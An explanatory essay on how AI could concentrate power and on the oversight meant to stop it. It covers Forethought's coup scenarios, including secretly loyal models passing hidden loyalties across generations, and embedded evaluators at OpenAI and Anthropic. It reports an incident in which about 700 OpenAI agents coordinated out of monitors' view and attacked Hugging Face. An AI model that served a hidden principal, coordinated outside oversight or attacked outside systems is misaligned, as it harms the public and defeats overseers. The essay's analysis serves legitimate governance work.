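# Professional AI oversight as a protection against concentrated AI-enabled power

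## How AI could concentrate power and what overseers are meant to prevent

Professional AI overseers examine, on behalf of others, how companies and governments build and use powerful AI. They include a company's own safety staff and board members as well as outside evaluators, auditors and government officials. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have often focused on loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways people cannot readily correct. Overseers may also have to guard against someone using AI to escape every check on their power, which could happen even if the AI works exactly as intended.

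AI-enabled power is economic, political or military power that someone holds because AI does work that once needed many people. Frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, sell access to their models and also use them internally, often before a public release and sometimes without one. This internal deployment matters for the concentration of power because a few people inside the company may then control more capable AI than anyone outside it.

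### Why power has needed many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry the weapons, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce what the state and its army consume. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from this dependence to examine how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a state. Any of the people a ruler needs can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused orders to help in a coup.

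Large projects outside politics also depend on many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, as Hadshar notes in her 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that this need limits "how crazy your project can be".

Coups show how this works. In episode *46* of the podcast AXRP, Davidson explains them using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. While everyone expects the army to defend the government, anyone who moves against it can expect arrest, even in an army that dislikes the government. The plotters have to change that expectation. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy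 a few important buildings. When nobody contradicts the announcement, it seems true. Some plotters have called the senior officers to a meeting, told them that everyone there had already agreed, and watched for objections. In this way a tenth of an army can, in principle, take a country from a majority that would have preferred the old government.

Winning over the army may still not be enough. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A leader already in office can take a slower route, the executive coup, in which he fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step until nothing restrains him. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of the whole process. This kind of leader also needs followers, and has to offer them an ideology or justification they can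 accept. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200, and notes that stable democracies have rarely suffered them.

AI could remove the need for followers. Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI well beyond what existed then. Such AI would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber attack, strategy and persuasion, and could also control robots. If these systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, would do 30 days of human thinking in one day. These figures rest on assumptions about a technology that may not arrive on that schedule, but the political argument requires only that AI can do the work. A leader who could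 replace workers with AI would no longer need their agreement. AI could take the place of soldiers who might have refused orders, and a general strike would lose most of its force. Davidson suggests that, with such AI, the officers in Ghana might have replaced the parts of society that stopped cooperating.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought names three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier.

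**Singular loyalty** means that an AI workforce obeys one leader, even when human staff might have refused. This loyalty can be open. Leaders benefit from obedient systems whether or not they plan to seize power, and they have legitimate authority, which makes it hard to specify when a system should disobey them. Laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about what the law is. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

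Existing law may not prevent a president from having a robot army that obeys only him or her. Davidson thinks that under the US Constitution the armed forces are clearly meant to serve the Constitution and not the president personally. But its drafters did not have robot armies in mind, and he is not confident that its literal text would forbid such an army.

An AI system has a **secret loyalty** if it is built toserve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to create one. In this scenario, the executive first replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tells those systems to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Each generation helps develop the next and passes the loyalty on, until descendants of the original models are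 designing or running military equipment. The start is the hardest part because an uncompromised model or a human colleague might notice and object, whereas later generations are developed by systems that already cooperate.

A secret loyalty would have to be much more flexible than a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs. The model would have to serve its hidden principal reliably in situations nobody had planned for. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

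Another obstacle, according to Davidson, is that armies will use hundreds of specialised AI systems in many kinds of equipment rather than a single model. The plotter's AI would have to design all of these so that the plotter keeps control, while contractors and security officers look for flaws. He thinks this might turn out to be too hard, and counts it as a reason for hope.

**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. The cost of training already restricts frontier development to a handful of organisations, and a government might merge them into a single national project. One company might also get far ahead of the rest if its AI systems carry out AI research themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement. Its chief executive might then reserve the newest model for a small circle, citing security.

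Today nobody can build a private army in secret, because it takes many people a long time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of small drones, with no human workers present who could warn anyone, and then uses the drones against key military and government officials.

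The three features reinforce each other, though a coup may not need all of them. Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough on its own, since a president with an obedient robot army would not need a brilliant strategy. If even a tenth of the robots obeyed the plotter and the rest took no action during a constitutional crisis, that tenth could seize power before anyone else could stop it. He is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal systems installed in the government and the armed forces.

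Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He gives a similar number for AI systems taking over by themselves. He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will have the most powerful AI, that checks on their leaders will be weak and that those leaders will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that anyone would go on to do something egregious, or that the technical plan would work, and suggested something like 40 per cent for each. Multiplying the two gives 16 per cent, before accounting for the chance that the earlier conditions don't hold. He wondered whether his estimate was too low, because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup. He did not say what period the estimate covers. It is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past cases to test it against.

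### Seizure by people, gradual concentration and AI takeover

Hadshar describes how power could also become concentrated gradually, without a coup, largely through economic change. Governments now have a material reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because working citizens pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, much as it does in some states that depend on oil revenue. Citizens would also lose the value of their labour, the one asset that nobody can easily take from them.

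With AI, money would buy more than it does now. A billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. A billionaire using AI would mainly need more computing power to run more copies of the AI.

Hadshar calls the other part of the process epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it. Events may move too fast to follow without AI advisers, and those advisers may favour the companies that built them. In the interview with Qureshi, she described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. Most people have no job, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts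 wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Democracy does not end on any particular day in this scenario, and perhaps nobody breaks a law.

Hadshar herself calls the economic routes quite speculative, and her profile for 80,000 Hours lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive lead. Competition may keep capable models available to ordinary customers, and people who have power now, including voters and the press, will try to keep it. Forecasts of automation do not settle the matter. In the survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but the corresponding year for automating all human occupations was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date is very reliable.

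There is also an argument for some concentration. A single AI developer could be more careful because it would have no competitors to race against, and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Hadshar replies that the struggle to become that single developer would raise the stakes for everyone and encourage risk-taking. She does not claim to know which effect is larger.

AI systems might also gain power for themselves, which is the most serious form of loss of control. This danger overlaps with the danger from human plotters. A model that someone deliberately made secretly loyal could look much the same to an inspector as a model that developed a hidden goal by accident during training. Forethought also points out that a plotter might carry out a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared to be on his side, and then lose power to them. Fear of this may deter some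 would-be plotters.

The remedies for loss of control and for a coup overlap less. Much technical safety research aims to make AI do what its operator wants, which does nothing to stop an operator who wants to rule alone. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, observed that the technology behind a loyal robot army "is just alignment", researchers' name for that aim. Davidson agreed that the two dangers require watching different things. Someone who fears loss of control looks for rogue deployments, meaning AI systems that run without permission. A coup might instead rely on authorised deployments, so guarding against one means looking at how people in the company and the government use their computing power.

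An inspector who checks only that a model behaves as its makers intended will therefore pass a model they designed to obey one person. It matters whether an overseer examines who commands the AI or mainly whether the AI behaves safely. The table lists what an overseer would have to see in each case. The rows on loyalty and access draw on Forethought's recommendations to AI companies, and the row on gradual concentration draws on Hadshar's account.

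| Danger | What an overseer would have to see |
|---|---|
| Seizure through singular loyalty | The written rules for the model's behaviour, especially whose orders it follows when they conflict with the law; the terms of government and military contracts |
| Seizure through secret loyalty | The inside of the model, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code |
| Seizure through exclusive access | Which models exist inside the company, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power |
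| Gradual concentration | Deals between companies and governments; who owns the computing power; any slant in the advice that widely used AI systems give |
| AI systems gaining power themselves | Tests for goals that the developers did not intend; signs of AI systems running without permission |

### The case for professional overseers

Voters, journalists and members of a legislature can see very little of this for themselves. The case for giving the job to professionals has four premises:

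1. AI-enabled power is growing out of public sight.
2. Outsiders lack the knowledge to judge it.
3. Trained people with access can detect abuse early.
4. When they detect abuse, somebody acts on it.

Hadshar supports the claim about secrecy. She expects the public to learn little by default about what AI systems can do, what deals their owners make and how they divide up computing power, and she notes that companies already use some models they have not released. Filan is more doubtful about how much a company can hide, because employees move between rival companies. He felt sure that outsiders would have heard if a leading model had a completely new design. This is a fair point about methods, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders would know who gives the models their instructions. Critics who expect power to stay distributed object instead that there may be no great growth of power to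 watch.

Few people dispute that outsiders lack the knowledge, but people disagree about what to do. Forethought wants independent auditors to have deep enough access to verify what companies disclose, so that officials without technical training can hold the companies to account. Hadshar helped write Forethought's report but leans towards broader measures. She would give the public AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and ensure that legislators, judges and investigative journalists can use frontier AI. She considers audits for secret loyalties helpful but narrower. The two approaches can be combined, but better tools would not replace access, since a journalist with an excellent AI system still cannot analyse records that a company keeps to itself.

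The claim about early detection is the weakest of the four, and Forethought itself raises many of the doubts about it. An auditor may have less capable AI than the company it is auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data. If one project is far ahead of the rest, the only AI good enough to help with the audit may come from that project and share the loyalty the audit is meant to detect.

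Misuse can also resemble ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and searching for security flaws is the first step in both repairing and exploiting them. A pattern of misuse may emerge only over many sessions. Forethought proposes giving auditors the same powerful research models that the company uses, and keeping several comparable companies in existence so that their systems can monitor each other. These measures help less when power concentrates gradually. Hadshar warns that people may find it hard to tell normal corruption from a permanent shift of power, and an overseer could too.

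Forethought and 80,000 Hours both concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Hadshar gives further reasons to doubt that anyone would act: events may move too fast for institutions to respond, war and unemployment may take up everyone's attention, and many influential people may be getting too rich to object.

Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for one side to remove alone, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. It also argues that many people who would take power if it were easy to get would not go to great lengths for it, so it may be enough to keep the opportunity from arising. Overseers can therefore be useful even if they never uncover a plot, because routine inspection can deter potential plotters, but only while they believe that discovery would have bad consequences for them.

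Oversight can also shift power to the people who control the overseers. Hadshar's profile gives the example of stricter government supervision of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Forethought therefore proposes that companies share sensitive information with several parties, including a significant number of their own employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors.

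## Oversight posts inside AI companies

The overseers with the best view of a frontier AI company work inside it. Some are safety staff, and others sit on board committees or on bodies meant to hold the company to a stated mission. In 2026 companies also began to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Safety staff usually have the most information but the least power to intervene, because their employer can dismiss them. A board committee may have the power to block a release, but its members rely on managers to tell them about problems that could justify doing so.

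### Safety staff

Safety staff test new models, monitor those already in use and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI they work under the Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for deciding when a model is safe to deploy, whether internally or to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The framework commits OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches the "critical" level in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research.

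Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers OpenAI's change of legal structure a major loss for the public, doubts how firmly the company is committed to this procedure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates this framework, but the framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and the commitment to stop development, and it applies mostly to models available outside the company. The advisory group's authority therefore seems to rest on company policy alone, and legal backing is weakest for models that only insiders can use.

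Inside access also did not let OpenAI's staff prevent a serious incident in July 2026. About 700 of the company's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, did not run on the evaluations involved. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

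In this account, people saw the signs but misjudged them. It describes no case of a manager overruling an alarm raised by safety staff. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so some staff may have stopped finding such behaviour alarming. An overseer with the power to halt the evaluations could have used it only if someone had reported what the team saw in May or what the responders saw in June.

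### OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. Until October 2025, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. The business then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have duties to a public mission as well as to stockholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in exchange for 20 concessions, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

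Under the concession that Not For Private Gain considers most important, the corporation's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety and security. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit alone appoints these directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models, and can require safeguards or stop a release. The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and must publish a yearly report on its progress towards that mission.

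The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions before a final review had held up others. He reported no pushback. This is encouraging, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges, but Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

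In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain also found reasons to doubt that the nonprofit supervises the corporation closely. The committee consists of part-time board members. The nonprofit has hired people to make grants and run its operations, but there is no public evidence that anyone oversees the corporation full time. At the time of the assessment, the nonprofit had not yet appointed a chief executive. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the attack.

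The two boards also have almost the same members. Kolter is the only director on the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the corporation's, so the others oversee a company they help direct. The agreements with the attorneys general require at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website.

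OpenAI had also not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year, so the text did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. The framework had no safeguards for models at the critical level either. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but it classified a new model, Astra, as critical in cyber operations without having added them. In August the company paused some training and evaluation work and promised to revise the framework.

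Much of this assessment rests on what OpenAI has not published, and the committee may have undisclosed briefings and helpers. The missing director and the outdated framework are firmer evidence, since anyone could check them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

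The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. If "safety and security" means only that models should not behave dangerously, the committee might have no authority over a contract that put a well-behaved model under one person's control. The group also asks OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its power over directors, and the committee its rights, after the company goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

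Anthropic has a body with a similar purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, the company said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Electing directors is a slower and less direct power than a right to hold back a particular model.

### Licensing the engineers

An engineer who thinks an order is dangerous can obey it, resign, or refuse and risk dismissal. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Chinmayi Sharma (2023) proposed making refusal safer by turning AI engineering into a licensed profession, like medicine or civil engineering. She wrote a month after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, which she thought showed the limits of voluntary self-governance.

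Under her plan, Congress or the states would pass a law requiring engineers to hold a licence to build AI. A licensing body made up of AI engineers would decide what counts as building AI and what degrees, exams or experience a licence requires. It would also write binding codes of conduct and practice guidelines. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke them, and a professional board could fine the engineer, put them on probation or revoke their licence. People harmed by a badly built system could sue the engineer for malpractice. The court would ask whether the engineer had followed the profession's standards, and would not treat a bad outcome as proof of negligence.

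A licensed engineer would have a duty that ranks above the employer's orders. Today, a manager who wants to skip safety checks to meet a launch date can overrule an engineer who objects, or give the job to someone more cooperative. With licensing, the engineer would risk her livelihood by obeying, and so would any replacement, because the company could lawfully hire only licensed engineers. The company could also be liable if it forced an engineer to break the standards. Sharma compares this with a hospital, whose board controls the budget but cannot make cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice.

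Licensing of this kind would make it easier for engineers to refuse a chief executive, but only while he still needs them. AI systems that carry out AI research could replace them, and those systems would have no licence to lose. Sharma wants engineers to officially approve a finished product, as senior lawyers and doctors do. If the law required this approval for every model, including those for internal use, the company would still need at least one person who could refuse to give it.

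The profession's code would determine whether that person refuses to build a model that obeys a single leader. Sharma's examples of bad practice concern biased or private training data, missing documentation, and carelessness in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The profession could add a rule against singular or secret loyalty in models, but she does not propose one. Some of her critics doubt that any settled standards exist to enforce. She replies that other professions began with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them over time.

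Licensing can also protect insiders from competition. Economists, most famously Milton Friedman, have objected to medical licensing because practitioners who write the entry rules profit from having fewer competitors and may make those rules stricter than public safety requires. In AI, many of the engineers qualified to write the rules would come from the largest companies. A degree requirement could exclude capable people who taught themselves, and a code written by employees of a few companies might suit those companies. Licensing could therefore leave even fewer people able to build advanced AI.

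Sharma answers part of this objection. She argues that licensing companies or products would entrench incumbents, whereas engineers who leave to start a rival company can take their personal licences with them and show them to investors and clients. She also expects professional rules to make companies share information about serious risks. This would help licensed engineers who want to leave a dominant employer, but not people who cannot get a licence, and the profession would still decide who gets one.

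### From outside testing to embedded evaluation

A company can also bring in people it does not employ. Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For some tests, the company let testers read the model's written reasoning or gave them versions with fewer safety restrictions so that they could measure the underlying abilities. By default, it provided only models intended for the public or for use in products. Such testing can show what a model is able to do, but it reveals little about how the company uses the model.

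In early 2026, participating AI companies gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a new model was coming out. This helps guard against exclusive access, because ordinary tests are triggered by a release and would miss a model that a company keeps for itself.

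Outside researchers also worked on OpenAI's premises that summer, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one person to study the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, had an escort on site, and used company devices that never left the building.

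Evaluators need enough time to examine everything they are allowed to see. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

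On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier AI company to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators. This was the first of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Amodei expected agreement on common standards to go better if embedded evaluators could verify what each company was doing.

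Amodei wanted the evaluators to have "employee-like access", which ordinarily means access to systems, records and colleagues comparable to that of staff who do similar work. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Nolan (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Altman responded the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called such evaluators a good idea and said that OpenAI would have them too.

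The duties Amodei listed are checking and reporting. They do not include the power to stop a training run or a release, so an embedded evaluator who finds something alarming has to persuade someone else to act.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff.

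Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. These figures give little indication of how many people will work in Anthropic's offices or for how long, and Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open. There were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive. Accenture may work for other developers, and Anthropic planned to bring in more evaluators within weeks. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would pay for its own part in a pilot.

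Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. The two companies already did business together, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day the choice was announced, asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".

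If Faculty's staff can follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, they might notice an executive reserving a powerful model for a small group. But the tasks Anthropic named concern model behaviour and the strength of safeguards, and nobody has publicly asked Faculty to examine who gives the models instructions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms. OpenAI promised assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training). The table uses the published descriptions to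 compare the four agreements with Anthropic's arrangement.

| Evaluator | Task | Team and duration | Systems and records | Staff available for interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture), at Anthropic | Evaluate and red-team models; assess alignment; test safeguards | Details still open in September 2026; investment planned over five years | Models in training; decisions about building and deployment | Employees, directly |
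| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, monitoring systems | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Not reported | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions and monitoring records from that run | Not among the forms of access listed for the run |
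| Transluce, at OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not reported | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment by analysing the inside of models | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the terms cover only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Within those limits, Apollo can examine the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and test intermediate checkpoints with its own questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not to avoid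 looking bad. Outside readers will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has applied this distinction honestly, because Apollo cannot examine the withheld information.

If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. For a technical question, this may only cause a delay. But an employee who suspects that an executive is misusing a model could not tell Apollo's team in confidence, even though that employee may be the only source of the information.

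METR has more freedom but a narrower subject. It studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR decides independently what to look for in that run and can adapt its experiments as it learns more. In October it had proposed a broader assessment of the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. METR had also said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees who study similar questions.

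Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. If so, Goodfire is closer to a specialist supplier than to an overseer, which is unfortunate because its methods might help find a secret loyalty in a model.

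All four organisations are investigating whether OpenAI's models behave as the company intends, or whether the company would notice if they did not. These are good tests for loss of control. They could also help against a loyalty that a few insiders had secretly added, because such a model might try to evade OpenAI's safeguards, which is what Apollo is looking for. But a model that OpenAI's leaders had openly trained to obey them could pass. None of the published tasks includes examining who inside OpenAI uses its strongest models, how much computing power they receive, or what the company has promised the government.

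### Employee-like access and the terms agreed

An employee who notices something odd can usually ask the colleague who wrote the code, search old messages and follow the problem into another team's work. OpenAI's assessors can do much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff is valuable because it shows outside researchers what they have overlooked.

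The missing messages would matter even more to someone checking for misuse of power. Messages between staff might show who asked for a change in a model's behaviour, or whether a colleague objected, which the model's test results do not show.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what it examines. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, was previously the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

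Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements do not fulfil the promise, but he welcomes them because he thinks OpenAI chose credible organisations and gave them worthwhile questions without being forced to. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety pact between companies and the US government, but did not mention Altman's 12 September statement. The accord's standard is independent assessment of a company's safety controls, which is easier to meet than employee-like access. Mowshowitz suspects a retreat but hopes that the first phase will lead to something better.

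OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said that the access covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, and that OpenAI had chosen those that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

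According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, and some evaluators do work with several companies. This concern can justify escorts, company laptops and limits on copying. It is a weaker reason for companies to choose which employees an evaluator may speak to, since an approved employee can reveal a trade secret as easily as anyone else.

The lack of standards does not explain the gap either, since Anthropic acknowledged the same lack in September and still described its evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic had not yet settled the details of that arrangement, while OpenAI's critics are judging specific terms. Faculty's access may look narrower too once Anthropic decides which messages its evaluators can read and which meetings they can attend.

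## Auditors and supervisors established by governments

Embedded evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them. A law can go further by giving officials the power to obtain a company's records, fine the company for withholding them, and stop a model the officials consider too dangerous. By the end of 2026 few governments had all of these powers over frontier AI companies. The European Union came closest. American states mostly required companies to publish safety documents and report incidents, while the federal government relied on voluntary agreements.

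### How supervision works

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee frontier AI companies roughly as they oversee banks. He wrote the post for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, examine a new product before the bank sells it, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They do not have to open an investigation first. Wills reduces this to two elements, strong powers to gather information and the discretion to judge when and how to act on it.

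A legislature would first forbid AI companies from doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Each company would send the supervisors regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. If a report raised a concern, the supervisors could ask for more information about a particular system, read the documents on what the model can and cannot do, and sit in on internal meetings.

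Supervisors might pass on a good safety practice from one company to another, or informally advise a company to change something. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment or require changes to the model, and in an extreme case they could revoke the company's licence. Wills expects companies to cooperate because those that volunteer information can hope for lighter treatment.

A supervisor who had seen AI agents exchanging messages at another company might have recognised the danger that OpenAI's staff missed in May 2026, and told OpenAI to halt its cyber evaluations before the attack on Hugging Face. But the supervisor would first have needed to hear about the messages at OpenAI, and companies are unlikely to report what their own staff consider unimportant. Supervisors can partly get around this problem by interviewing junior employees and attending ordinary meetings.

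A fixed rule has to specify in advance what companies must not do. Wills thinks such rules are a poor fit for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and the gravest risks are still speculative. A strict rule might block useful work because of a danger that never appears, and a lenient one might be out of date by the time a danger does appear. Supervisors can gather information for years while restricting very little, then act quickly once they have evidence.

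Wills also expects supervisors to learn about advances that a company has not announced and to monitor how it uses AI in its own work. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would cover neither.

Governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety, where companies also tend to have more expertise than the state. But officials in those industries have broad agreement on what a failure looks like and long records of accidents to learn from. A supervisor looking for abuse of AI-enabled power would have neither. Wills also wants legislators to define the task narrowly, so that supervisors concentrate on the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. His example of misuse is weapons development. Supervisors of this kind would probably look for concentrated power only if the law required it.

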